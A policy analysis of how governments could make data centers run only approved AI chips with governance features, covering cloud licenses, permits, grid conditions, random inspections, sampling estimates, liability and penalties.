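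The January 2026 rule that allowed H200 sales to China was another step in this direction. Under that rule, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), buyers must check their own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access. BIS can require this because buyers who want the chips need US government approval first.

A supplier has similar power over its customers. Nvidia has reportedly asked its cloud partners to limit their business with Chinese companies, in addition to its planned location checks. Nvidia can act faster than a legislature, and a cloud company that wants the next generation of chips will find it hard to refuse. But such a condition binds only Nvidia's partners, and Nvidia can drop it when its commercial interests change. A cloud company that disagrees with Nvidia also has no regulator to appeal to.

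Nvidia would be badly placed to enforce a use rule by contract. It could require its partners to keep the governance features on its own chips switched on. But forbidding them to install other makers' chips without such features would shut out its competitors, and the US Justice Department has already opened an antitrust investigation into the company. A government, by contrast, can apply the same condition to every maker's chips.

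### Data centers that rent nothing out

The most obvious objection to cloud licensing is that some of the largest data centers aren't used to sell computing. A company can train a model on its own chips in its own building and sell only the finished product. Without cloud customers, it might not need a cloud license, and it could then fill the building with unapproved chips.

The objection has less force for companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which sell cloud services and also run their own AI systems, often on the same kinds of chips. A regulator could make the license cover every accelerator such a company operates, including those it keeps for itself. Otherwise the company could put approved chips in the halls it rents out and unapproved ones in the halls it uses for its own models, then move customers' work between them when nobody was checking.

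Lawmakers could also stop companies from disguising a rental as internal use. A developer might set up a subsidiary to own a data center and then use its computing without paying, or several developers might jointly own and share a data center. The licensing rules could treat any computing that one legal entity provides to another as a sale, even if it is free. A single company that owned its chips and used them alone would still not need a license.

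Finished AI services, such as chatbots, raise a similar problem because the customer buys a model's output and never controls the chips. If a cloud license covered only the rental of machines, a company in a non-participating state could run its model on unapproved chips and sell access to it in every participating state. A license that covered every online service using an accelerator would also apply to translation tools and photo editors. Lawmakers could require a license only for services that use more than a set amount of computing, but they would rely mainly on the foreign company for that figure.

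So a cloud license alone can't enforce a rule on chip use. It would work for computing that companies sell, and it is one of the few ways to influence data centers abroad. But to cover a domestic company that uses its own chips, the rule has to apply to whoever operates them, whether or not anyone else pays for the computing. Representative Foster's proposed license to operate advanced GPUs would do this, and so would a condition attached to the data center building.

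## Could permits and grid connections exclude unapproved chips?

A company that trains models on its own chips may not need a cloud license, but it does need a building permit and a great deal of electricity. A government could make either one conditional on running only approved chips. However, officials approve buildings and power lines years before the operator chooses its chips, and the operator will replace those chips several times while the building stands. A rule about which chips a data center may use would therefore fit much better in an operating license, or in a lasting condition on the power supply, than in a building permit.

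### Who approves a data center

In the United States a large data center needs approvals from several offices, most of them local:

| Approval | Who usually grants it | What officials look at | What continues after opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land use | City or county | Noise, traffic, height, water | Conditions that also bind later owners |
| Building and electrical work | City or county building department | Structure, wiring, fire safety | Little, until the next major alteration |
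| Air pollution | State or local environmental agency | Exhaust from backup generators and gas turbines | Emission limits; the largest polluters must renew every five years |
| Grid connection | Local utility, often with the regional grid operator | How much power the site needs and who pays for new lines | A supply contract |

Other countries divide the work differently. In England, the local council grants planning permission, but ministers can take over the decision on a large project.

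These officials have little reason to ask which AI chips a data center will use, and they may not be allowed to act on the answer. An authority can usually impose only conditions related to the permit's purpose. A county that refused to rezone a field because of a chip's firmware would probably lose in court. Lawmakers would first have to give the authority power to set conditions on chips, or create a separate license.

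### Buildings outlast chips

A developer who applies for land use approval in 2027 might open the building in 2029. Nvidia releases a new generation of chips about once a year, so the developer can't say at the time of application which chips the building will hold. The developer may not even know who will use the building, since many developers build a shell and lease it.

A county could still approve the building on condition that whoever occupies it runs only approved chips. Land use conditions can last as long as the building, as noise limits often do. But someone has to check that the occupant complies, and a county usually inspects a building closely only during construction.

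Large cloud companies expect servers to last about five or six years, so a building that stands for 30 years could hold five or six generations of chips. Replacing the chips usually requires no new land use approval. If the new servers draw no more power than the old ones, the operator may not need to go back to the utility either.

Renewing a license every few years helps but is not enough. If a regulator checked the chips only at five-year renewals, as with the largest air permits, an operator could install unapproved chips just after one renewal and retire them just before the next. The license would therefore also have to require the operator to register each new batch of chips and get it cleared before switching it on.

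### A 100-megawatt example

Suppose a developer plans a 100-megawatt data center in a participating state. Each accelerator needs about two kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, so the site can run about 50,000. The operator plans to install 20,000 chips in 2029 and 30,000 in 2030, and to replace the first 20,000 in 2034. The operator needs a three-year operating license.

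| Date | What happens | Could officials stop unapproved chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | The developer applies for land use approval and a grid connection | No, because nobody has chosen any chips |
| Late 2027 | The county approves the land use | No, but it can set a condition for later |
| 2028 | The developer gets its building permit and an air permit for backup generators | No; the plans show floors, cables and cooling |
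| Mid-2029 | The utility switches on the first 40 megawatts, and the operating license begins | Yes, if the operator must clear its first batch before power flows |
| 2030 | The utility raises the supply to 100 megawatts | Yes, on the same terms |
| 2032 | The regulator renews the license | It could find unapproved chips that are already running |
| 2034 | The operator replaces the first batch and uses no more power than before | Only if the license or supply contract covers each new batch |

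In 2034 a broker offers the operator 5,000 unapproved chips at a discount. The county sees no building work and the utility sees no change in demand, so neither has a reason to investigate. The license requires the operator to submit serial numbers and attestations before switching the chips on. An honest operator does this and returns the chips when the regulator rejects them. But if the operator is dishonest and submits nothing, the chips run until an inspector finds them or the license comes up for renewal in 2035.

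The 2029 check gives the regulator the most leverage, because the data center can't earn anything until it has electricity. By 2034 the operator already has power, so the regulator can only threaten to cut it off.

That threat is blunt because a utility can't cut off 5,000 unapproved chips in one hall without cutting off the whole site, including 45,000 approved chips and whatever services customers run on them. A more proportionate penalty would lower the site's power limit by the 10 megawatts that the 5,000 chips use. The operator could shut down approved chips instead, but the unapproved ones would then no longer give it any extra computing power.

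Many data centers have several tenants, who install their own servers in rented space. The utility's customer is the landlord, who may have no right to look inside the tenants' racks. A condition on the power supply would force landlords to write the chip rule into their leases. Regulators could avoid this by requiring an operating license for each tenant that runs accelerators.

### Texas and the remote switch

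Texas already requires some large power users to have control equipment before they connect to the grid. Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, applies to sites that want 75 megawatts or more, although the state's utility commission can set a lower threshold. Sites that connect after 31 December 2025 must first have equipment that lets the utility cut their power remotely during shortages severe enough for the grid operator to order blackouts. Developers must also disclose whether they have made a similar request elsewhere in Texas, because many apply in several places and build in only one.

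The hypothetical 100-megawatt site would fall under this law. Its owner would have to accept a switch that gives an outside party some control over the data center, as some governance features do. But the switch sits where power enters the site and doesn't involve the chips. The utility may use it only in an emergency, not to punish the owner for breaking other rules.

The threshold would also be far too high for a rule on chip use, since a 70-megawatt site could hold 35,000 chips and stay below it. Lawmakers could lower the threshold, but electricity demand is a poor way to find small clusters. The draft treaty on superintelligence would require reporting at 16 H100s, which use about 24 kilowatts. That is roughly the average demand of 20 American homes, too little for a utility to notice.

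### Federal standards for data centers on the grid

The federal government has begun to treat large data centers as a risk to the grid. *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (Wilson, Li and Grostefon, 2026) describes a 16 July order from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates power transmission between states. FERC gave the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's technical standards, until 31 December 2026 to file mandatory standards for data centers and similar facilities. FERC did not set a size threshold or say what the standards should contain.

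FERC acted because data centers can suddenly stop drawing power. In July 2024, a fault on a transmission line in Virginia led data centers to drop about 1,500 megawatts of demand. In Texas, the grid has lost between 100 and 450 megawatts of large computing load more than 25 times. A sudden drop is dangerous because power plants keep producing electricity that nobody is using, which disturbs the grid's voltage and frequency.

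Wilson and colleagues expect that large data centers will have to register with NERC and will then have duties separate from those of their utilities. The maximum penalty is about $1.58 million per violation per day. For comparison, 5,000 chips rented out at $2 an hour each earn $240,000 a day. If lawmakers set a penalty of that size for running unapproved chips, an operator that expected to be caught would have no commercial reason to run them.

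A register of large data centers, with continuing duties and daily fines, provides much of what a use rule needs. Congress would have to pass a law before FERC could add chip requirements, though. FERC's authority here is over the reliable operation of the grid, and whether an accelerator can prove its location has no obvious bearing on that.

Grid regulators might even object to some governance features. If an attacker stole the key to a remote shutdown function and disabled 750,000 chips drawing two kilowatts each, demand would fall by 1,500 megawatts at once, as much as in the Virginia incident. A rule requiring remote limits would need a way to slow chips down gradually, and letting NERC review it would be sensible.

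### Faster connections in return for security

Data center builders would accept conditions more readily in exchange for a faster grid connection, which is what they want most. In 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposed to FERC that data centers be connected faster if they can reduce their power demand on request and accept binding security controls.

The proposed controls would protect systems that affect the grid, such as cooling and the software that manages power demand, but they don't cover governance features in AI chips. A government could require approved chips as part of the same bargain, and many builders would probably accept, given the queues for grid connections. IFP cites a February 2026 filing in which the Virginia utility Dominion reported about 70 gigawatts of requests from large customers, nearly three times its highest demand ever. Some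 of these requests will never lead to a data center, because developers sometimes file several for the same project. Texas now asks about such duplicates.

The price of the features would probably be small compared with the cost of a delay. If they added $500 to each chip, the 100-megawatt site would pay $25 million more for its 50,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, the full site would earn that in under 11 days. Builders would object more to the scrutiny than to the cost, and some might rather accept a delay than the scrutiny.

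If every builder accepted the bargain, none would gain much, because a faster queue is valuable only when others are in a slower one. A voluntary offer also leaves out the operators that most want to avoid oversight. It could get many approved chips into use before a mandatory rule began, but it couldn't replace the rule.

It would also take a while. IFP thinks NERC's binding standards are unlikely to take effect before 2028, so it proposed interim controls. The 100-megawatt site would be just about in time for the binding standards.

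### Approving foreign sites in advance

The US Data Center Validated End User program, which approves foreign data centers in advance, comes closer to approving a site based on what is inside it. BIS asked each applicant for a plan to ensure that "no prohibited technology enters the environment" and that no prohibited vendor was in its supply chain. A participating state could ask for a very similar plan and define prohibited technology as unapproved chips.

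Several other requirements would carry over. Applicants had to accept on-site reviews by US officials, and their national governments had to give assurances about how they would use the technology. Every six months, an approved data center had to report its current inventory of chips, when each arrived, what the computing was for, and who the customers were. These reports deal with the timing problem because they continue after the first delivery. An operator could move chips within a country only to another of its own approved sites. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg note that the regulations would list each approved data center by name and location, so a chip seller could look up whether a site qualified.

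The US government can also revoke such approvals. The older version of the program covers factories, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) removed a former Intel chip plant in Dalian from the list with about four months' notice. The plant then needed individual licenses to receive American equipment. A data center that lost its approval could keep running the chips it had but would struggle to replace them.

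It is unclear whether the data center program still exists. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan to limit chip exports country by country, split the program in two. According to the notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*, a company with "universal" status needed only one authorization to build data centers almost anywhere outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. The government never enforced the Diffusion Rule, and BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote access.

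That could have restored the original program or ended it. Gayed (2026) reports in an investment newsletter article, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, that BIS removed the whole data center framework from the regulations, but he also describes the change as removing the program's "cap structure", which would be a smaller step. Morrison Foerster says only that BIS removed "most of" the Diffusion Rule. If the program is gone, data centers in Malaysia or Brazil that aren't American-owned must once again apply for licenses.

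### The EU's reporting duty

A government that wants to license data centers needs a list of them. The European Union has tried to make one for a different purpose. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires the operator of any data center with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report on it annually. The reports cover floor area, power, energy and water use, waste heat, renewable energy, and server and storage capacity. Data centers used only for defense or civil protection are exempt.

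A server with eight H100s draws about ten kilowatts, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 400 H100s. That is low enough to include any data center that could train a leading model, and many that couldn't. But operators don't have to report which accelerators they run, so a bank and an AI developer could file almost identical reports.

Only about a third of the data centers thought to be covered reported in the first round, which was due in September 2024. Some countries were late to write the duty into national law, and operators had little reason to fear a penalty. The EU also keeps the figures for individual data centers confidential, so outsiders can't easily see which ones failed to report.

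Adding chip models and serial numbers to the form would be simple, but two thirds of operators don't file it, so it would be a weak basis for a rule on which chips data centers may use. Operators would respond faster if utilities refused to connect large data centers without a registration number and sellers refused to ship chips to them. Finding sites that never applied for anything is a separate problem.

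### Could local officials judge a chip?

A county planning office may have only a handful of staff, none of whom will know how to read an attestation, but it could require a certificate from the national chip regulator before issuing a permit. A utility could do the same before connecting a site to the grid. American building inspectors already rely on a similar system when they check circuit breakers for the mark of a recognized laboratory instead of testing them. The regulator would do the technical work and would learn of each new site before it opened.

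Local officials' incentives are a harder problem than their knowledge. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centers, gets a large share of its tax revenue from them. Such a county won't want to find a reason to close one. Other counties might use a trivial error in a certificate as an excuse to block an unpopular project. It would be safer if the national regulator made the decision about chips and the local office checked only that the certificate exists.

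### Sites that make their own power

An operator that generates all its own electricity doesn't need a grid connection, so it could avoid any condition attached to one. Some builders already generate all their own power because the queues for grid connections are so long. This is expensive because the site needs spare generators in case some fail, and IFP considers it worse than connecting to the grid for both the developer and the public.

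Such sites usually still need an air permit, because most of them burn gas. But that requirement isn't much of a safeguard if an operator starts without the permit and disputes the need for it later. Bode reports in *ai data centers*, a series of posts on the blog Techdirt, that civil rights and environmental groups sued Elon Musk's company xAI in April 2026. The groups allege that xAI had not obtained the necessary permits for the 57 gas turbines that power its data centers near Memphis. If the allegation is correct, one of the world's best-known AI sites began operating without a legally required permit.

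Air permits may also become easier to get. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. gov't moves to suppress pushback on data centers* describes a proposed federal change that would let agencies issue them without public notice. A government that wants data centers built quickly will be reluctant to add conditions about chips to these permits, and a site that ran on solar panels and batteries might not need one. A license that applies to anyone who runs more than a set number of accelerators would cover all of these sites, whatever their power source.

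### Would builders go elsewhere?

Permits and grid connections might exclude unapproved chips, judging by Singapore's limits on data centers. Its government largely stopped approving new ones in 2019 because they used so much power and land. In 2023 it accepted four proposals, totaling about 80 megawatts, out of more than 20, with energy efficiency as one of the criteria. So companies will compete for a site under strict conditions if they want the location enough. But much of the construction went across the border to Johor, Malaysia.

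Singapore was refusing almost everyone, whereas a use rule would let in any builder that bought approved chips. As long as those chips were easy to get, the rule would give builders much less reason to leave than a ban or a long wait for power. If the chips were scarce or noticeably slower, the rule's effect would be closer to that of Singapore's refusals.

The reach of the condition also depends on where else a builder could go. An American state that adopted it alone could lose projects to a neighboring state with the same electricity market and customers. A national rule would remove that option. Under an international agreement, a builder would have to move to a non-participating country to avoid the condition, and it could lose its customers in participating countries if they also licensed foreign cloud companies. Losing those customers would deter a company that rents out computing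 more than one that trains models only for itself, which could move its chips abroad and bring back the finished model.

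## How would operators be inspected and punished?

Customs officers, cloud regulators and permit offices can turn away an unapproved chip if someone declares it. Otherwise, the government has to find the chip inside the data center. At a site it already knows about, the government could require an inventory of every accelerator, check the list against business records and signed reports from the chips, and then send inspectors at short notice.

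Nvidia's experience with one customer suggests that an inspection can settle little when it depends on the customer's cooperation. Megaspeed is a Singaporean company with data centers in Malaysia. Nvidia sent staff there after claims that the company was diverting chips to China. At the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang testified that the staff had found no evidence for the claims. But some chips were still in boxes, and the staff got the impression that Megaspeed did not want them to open some of the boxes, according to Malaysiakini's *Nvidia didn't find evidence chips sent to M'sia diverted* (2026). Nvidia's general counsel then put Megaspeed on a no-ship list. This happened in June 2025, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026), and Huang could not say at the hearing whether Nvidia had told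 the Commerce Department.

Megaspeed's import records showed tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw in the company's data centers, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarized in Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* also mentions gaps between the imports and Megaspeed's declared data center capacity. These gaps may have an innocent explanation, such as chips stored in a warehouse. The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). In November 2026, Megaspeed announced an audit to account for all its restricted GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

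Nvidia's staff visited as representatives of a supplier, so they couldn't insist on opening a box, and their only penalty was to stop selling. Government inspectors would need the right to open everything. A rule that only bars using unapproved chips would still allow operators to keep them in boxes, but inspectors would have to count the boxed chips to be able to tell later whether any had been installed.

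### From the inventory to the visit

A data center operator would have to give the regulator an inventory with the model, serial number and rack position of every accelerator, and update it whenever a chip arrives, moves, breaks or leaves. A senior manager would have to sign it.

An inventory lets the regulator catch honest mistakes, such as a batch of chips whose model isn't on the approved list, as well as serial numbers that another site has already registered. It also simplifies later enforcement, because a false entry can be an offense in itself, whatever the operator meant to do with the chip. But the regulator is still relying on the operator's claim that the listed chips exist and that their governance features work.

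Regular attestation reports, perhaps weekly, can reveal whether a listed chip has disappeared or runs the wrong firmware, because it won't give a valid answer. They won't reveal chips that the operator left off the list. If an operator has 10,000 chips and omits 100 unapproved ones, the other 9,900 will all answer and the report will show no problem. The regulator expects no reply from unlisted chips, so it can't use the reports to tell an unapproved chip from an empty rack position.

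Records from other companies can expose unregistered chips. If chip sellers must report their deliveries, the regulator might see that a site received 10,000 accelerators and registered only 9,900. Cloud sales, electricity use and network equipment provide rougher checks. At two kilowatts per chip, the 100 unlisted chips would add 0.2 megawatts to a site that draws about 20, and a warm afternoon could change the site's power use by more than that. Two thousand unlisted chips would add four megawatts, which would be much harder to explain. Comparing records therefore works best against large violations and against chips from sellers who report honestly.

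In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six "layers" of verification: power meters, network monitoring, security features in the chips, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance on its own, but many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't been tested against a serious attacker. They want to confirm which models and data the chips process, whereas an inspector who only needs to know whether a chip has working governance features can use much simpler equipment.

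On-site inspectors can find approved chips that someone has altered, as well as small numbers of unlisted chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early proposal for monitoring AI training through chips, explains that remote checks alone can't catch altered chips because an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its attestation. But most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are nearly impossible to hide from someone who examines it afterwards. Under the proposal, inspectors would confirm the chip's serial number, read its logs and look for tampering.

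Inspections have to be hard to predict. The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee approved accepts "periodic" audits. Rehman objects that inspections should be random or at very short notice, as some nuclear inspections are, so that operators can't move incriminating equipment away first. In countries that have accepted its stricter rules, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can get access with 24 hours' notice, or about two hours for a building on a site where its inspectors are already working. An operator would struggle to remove 10,000 accelerators in a day but could easily remove 100. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors install security cameras at declared sites to confirm that chips don't leave, which would also cover the hours between the notice and the visit.

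### How many chips to check

Inspectors don't need to examine all 10,000 chips. Suppose a site has *N* accelerators, *D* of them unapproved, and inspectors check *n* at random. Each unapproved chip has a chance of 1 − *n*/*N* of escaping the sample, so the chance that they all escape is about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*D*. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, inspectors set that expression equal to 0.05 and solve for *n*:

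*n* ≈ *N*(1 − 0.05^(1/*D*))

For a site with 10,000 accelerators, this gives:

| Unapproved chips in the building | Chips to check for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 |
| 100 | 295 |
| 10 | 2,590 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

Checking a few hundred chips will probably expose an operator if 1% of its chips are unapproved, but if only ten are unapproved, inspectors would need to check about a quarter of the chips at the site. Missing ten chips may be acceptable, since the draft treaty on superintelligence would not require reports for fewer than 16 H100s.

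The formula assumes that inspectors choose chips at random, that their test is reliable and that they choose from every chip in the building. Random selection is easy to arrange if the inspectors' own computer picks the chips once the inspectors are on site.

Inspectors need a larger sample if their test is imperfect. If it detects only 80% of unapproved chips, they must divide the sample size by 0.8, which raises it from 295 to about 370. If the test also wrongly fails one in 1,000 approved chips, checking 295 chips will produce at least one false alarm on about a quarter of visits to fully compliant sites.

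The hardest condition to meet is that the operator's list must be complete. If inspectors draw serial numbers from that list, they can never draw a chip that the operator left off it, however large the sample. Financial auditors face the same problem in warehouses and take two samples to deal with it. Inspectors could do the same. They would pick some serial numbers from the list and look for those chips, which tests whether the listed chips exist. They would also pick some rack positions and storage shelves from a floor plan they had checked themselves, and look up whatever they found there in the list. Only the second sample can turn up an unlisted chip. If a site had 1,000 approved chips that all answered their challenges and 200 undeclared, unapproved ones, checking 18 positions would be enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one undeclared chip.

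Four inspectors could check 295 randomly chosen chips in a little over two days, assuming 15 minutes per server. Each server usually holds eight accelerators, so some of the chips would share a server, leaving roughly 265 servers to inspect.

Inspectors could also split the sample among several visits. Checking 36 chips gives a 30% chance of finding at least one of the 100 unapproved chips. Eight such visits, or 288 checks in total, give a 94% chance, as long as the unapproved chips stay in place. Inspectors lose almost nothing by splitting the sample, and the operator can never assume that this year's inspection is over.

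Sampling also works against a company that spreads its violations thinly. If the company puts ten unapproved chips in each of 100 sites, a sample of 295 chips at one site has only a 26% chance of including any of them. But if inspectors sample all 100 sites this way, they should find unapproved chips at about 26 sites. Shavit makes a similar point about several companies that each contribute a few chips to one forbidden training run, and suggests treating all their chips as a single stock.

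### Following up a mismatch

At the failure rate assumed earlier, a site of 10,000 chips would have ten failed remote checks every week even if no one cheated. The operator would have to repair each chip or hand over the broken board within the grace period. Failures scattered around the building are probably ordinary faults, but inspectors should visit the site if all ten chips came from the same batch and the same broker.

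Since false alarms are common, inspectors should give a chip that fails a second, different test before considering a fine. If the chip fails again, they could seal the server, count everything in that hall and interview the technicians who installed it. Inspectors should pay particular attention to retired chips. Each chip that leaves the inventory must have a receipt from a buyer, a repair shop or a recycler, and inspectors can ask that company whether it received the chip.

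Some operators will refuse to let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues note that under nuclear agreements, inspectors can presume that a party that won't cooperate is hiding a violation, and that a treaty can also make the refusal itself a violation. Shavit compares refusing an inspection to refusing to open the books in a financial audit, which is an indication of guilt. The penalty for refusing would have to be at least as large as the penalty for running unapproved chips, because otherwise an operator running them would do better to refuse.

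### Rights of entry and trade secrets

In the United States, government inspectors usually need a warrant if a business refuses to admit them. The Supreme Court ruled this in 1978, in a case about workplace safety inspections, but it also decided that inspectors can get a warrant without evidence against the particular business if they chose it under a neutral plan. Random selection would meet that standard and is also statistically sound. Congress could try to exempt chip inspections from the warrant requirement, as it has for mines, but in 2015 the Court described that exception as narrow. It would probably be safer to make consent to inspections a condition of the operating license.

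Inspectors have much weaker rights abroad. US officials made an in-person check at Megaspeed in Singapore in June 2025, but they did so alongside local law enforcement, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Under a use rule, each participating state would mostly inspect its own data centers, where it has courts and police.

Operators will worry that inspections could expose their secrets. An AI developer's trained model may be worth far more than the chips it runs on, and its customers' data may be confidential by law. Inspectors can check for governance features without seeing either, because they need only the serial number, the firmware fingerprint, the chip's signed reply to a challenge and a look at the hardware. Operators also have a legitimate concern about the device that sends the challenge, since they won't want to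 connect a government's computer to their network. Letting their engineers examine an identical device beforehand would help.

Shavit also suggests that operators who don't want inspectors in the building could remove the storage drives from the selected servers and send the servers to a neutral site. This protects secrets well, but inspectors who never enter the building can't count what else is in it. The method would work for a laboratory examination after a random count, but it couldn't replace the count.

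Inspections can also interrupt work. Technicians may have to switch off a server to examine its boards, which can halt a training run that uses thousands of other chips. Developers regularly save a model's progress during training, so inspectors could seal the chosen servers and wait for the next save before opening them.

The register also needs protection, because a list of every large cluster's location and size would interest competitors, foreign spies and saboteurs. The government could keep the register off the internet and let each official see only the sites assigned to them.

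### How many inspectors would it take?

Shavit estimated that checking 232,000 chips a year would catch a training run of about 10^25 operations anywhere in the world within 30 days of its end, with 90% probability. He assumed that the world had ten million chips and that each inspector could check 1,000 a year, so the work would require 232 inspectors. The IAEA had about 280 inspectors in 2021.

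A use rule would need more inspectors, because they would be looking for smaller groups of chips and the world now has about twice as many chips. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 100 unapproved chips at a site, inspectors must check about 3% of its accelerators, whether it has 10,000 or 100,000. If all of the 20.2 million chips that Epoch AI counted were at declared sites in participating states, visiting every site once a year would take about 600,000 checks. At Shavit's rate of 1,000 checks per inspector per year, that would require 600 inspectors worldwide. The rate is a guess, but it seems cautious. An inspector who spent 15 minutes on each chip would need only 250 hours, leaving most of the year for travel and paperwork.

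The US government has at most a few dozen export control officers abroad. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, his July testimony to a House committee, asked for money to increase the number of enforcement officials overseas from 25 to 65. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reports that a year earlier he wanted to go from 12 to 30. 정 (2026), writing for the South Korean news site iNews24 in late November, gives lower counts of eight officers in 2025 and 20 by the end of 2026, rising to 65 by the end of 2027 if Congress approves the budget. The sources may be counting different posts.

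These officers also have other work. A June 2026 amendment (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have each officer advise US embassies and meet with industry as well as check on buyers. AI chips are also only one of many goods they deal with.

Kessler told the committee that his enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle. He asked Congress to raise their budget from $122 million to $301 million and the number of positions from 299 to 669. That is about $450,000 per position, so 600 chip inspectors might cost $270 million a year. The chips they monitored would be worth roughly $500 billion at $25,000 each. Money is probably a smaller obstacle than hiring, because people who can examine an accelerator for tampering can earn a lot at the companies they would inspect.

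### Who is liable?

Many companies may be involved with the same chip. A leasing company might own 5,000 accelerators, which a tenant installs in a landlord's building. The tenant rents them to a larger cloud company, which rents them to an AI developer. If the chips turn out to be unapproved, each company can blame another.

BIS faced this problem in its November rule on remote access, which puts the duty to get a license on the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer. A use rule with the same wording would invite each company to assume that another had dealt with the matter. It would be better to give one company the main duty and the others smaller duties that match what they can see:

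| Company | What it can check | When it could be liable |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant that installs and runs the chips | Every chip | Always, with a lower penalty if a supplier deceived it and it reported the problem quickly |
| Leasing company that owns the chips | Purchase records | If it knew or should have known |
| Landlord | Deliveries and power use | If it ignored clear warning signs or obstructed inspectors |
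| Cloud company that resells the computing | Serial numbers and attestations from the tenant | If it didn't ask for them |
| AI developer | Attestations from the chips it rents | If it rents a large amount and didn't ask, or knew |

The tenant is the operator and has the main duty because it decides which chips run. US export law now gives some weight to what a company should have known. *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (Carlson 2025) describes a $140 million settlement with a maker of chip design software over exports to China. BIS's part of the case depended on what the company had reason to know, as well as what it actually knew. Under that standard, a landlord whose tenant had registered 1,000 chips but drew enough power for 3,000 would have to explain the gap.

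The operator may also be a public body, such as a national laboratory. Fining it only moves money from one government account to another. Penalties against the responsible officials and a public report would work better, and other participating states may have to insist on both.

### How large should the penalty be?

An operator that thinks only about money will break the rule if its gain is larger than the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If that chance is one in ten, the penalty must be more than ten times the gain to deter it. A regulator could easily end up with odds like that. If inspectors visit a tenth of all sites each year and have a 95% chance of finding a violation on each visit, an operator breaking the rule has a 9.5% chance of being caught that year.

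Suppose the operator of a 50,000-chip site buys 5,000 unapproved accelerators for $20,000 each instead of approved ones for $25,000. It saves $25 million, so the penalty must exceed $250 million. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties*, the maximum administrative fine under US export law in 2025 was $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. The operator paid $100 million for the chips, so if the purchase counted as one violation, the fine would be at most $200 million, which is slightly too low. Seizing the chips while they were nearly new would raise the total loss to about $300 million, which is enough. How lawmakers count violations matters much more than the maximum they set for each one, since the fine could reach almost $1.9 billion if each chip were a separate violation.

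If approved chips were scarce, an operator that couldn't buy them would gain the whole profit from using unapproved ones, not just a discount. At a profit of $1 per chip-hour, 5,000 chips earn about $44 million a year. Deterring the operator would then take a penalty of about $440 million for each year of use if the chance of detection were one in ten, or $88 million if it were one in two. Very large penalties are hard to impose, because courts may find them disproportionate and many companies can't pay them, so more inspections would often be the better investment.

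Fines aren't the only option. For the same site, the main penalties compare as follows, assuming that each chip rents for $2 an hour:

| Penalty | Cost to the operator | What happens to the unapproved chips | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Up to $200 million in this example | They keep running unless the regulator also orders them off | A small company may go bankrupt instead of paying |
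| Seizure | $100 million of new chips | The government removes them | The loss may fall on a leasing company that did nothing wrong |
| Lower power limit | About $240,000 a day | The operator must switch off 5,000 chips of some kind | The regulator still has to check which ones |
| Disconnection | About $2.4 million a day | They stop, unless the site has its own generators | Innocent customers lose service |
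| Loss of license | About $2.4 million a day | They must stop, but someone has to enforce the order | Regulators may hesitate to close a large site |

Seizing unapproved chips serves the rule's purpose best, since a fine alone leaves them in the data center. A sensible regulator would order the chips switched off the day inspectors confirmed they were unapproved, seize them after giving the operator a chance to object, and fine the operator for each day they had run. Closing the site would make sense if the operator lied to inspectors or broke the rule repeatedly. In case an operator can't pay its fines, the government could require a deposit before a site opens or make the parent company liable.

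Under US export law, BIS can act before a case is over. To prevent an imminent violation, it can issue a temporary order that bars a company from exports for up to 180 days, without hearing from the company first. Other companies may not take part in export transactions with it while the order lasts. A similar order could stop an operator from buying any accelerators while inspectors finished their work. After certain criminal convictions, BIS can deny export privileges for up to ten years. Individuals can go to prison for up to 20 years, which is likely to alarm a manager who has to sign the inventory more than a company fine would.

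Penalties under these laws have become much larger. BIS imposed $16 million in 2024 and $324 million in 2025, according to Kessler, who thinks too many companies used to treat violations as a cost of doing business. He cites settlements of $252 million with Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, and $36 million with Bosch. A few large cases account for much of the money, so the totals don't show how likely an ordinary violator is to get caught. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* adds that government training and outreach have slowed as fines have grown. Operators will make honest mistakes about which firmware version is on the approved list, and a telephone help line would prevent more of these mistakes than larger fines would.

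### Paying people to report violations

Installing several thousand accelerators takes technicians, buyers, accountants and network engineers, and some of them will know that the chips are missing from the inventory. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs relatively simple and ready to use, unlike most of the technical layers. They are unsure how well the programs work, since that depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are.

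If 20 employees know about a violation and each has a 5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 64%. With five employees, it is 23%. People who work together influence each other, so the real figures could be quite different. Whistleblowers are most useful against large violations, and they can tell inspectors which site to visit and where to look.

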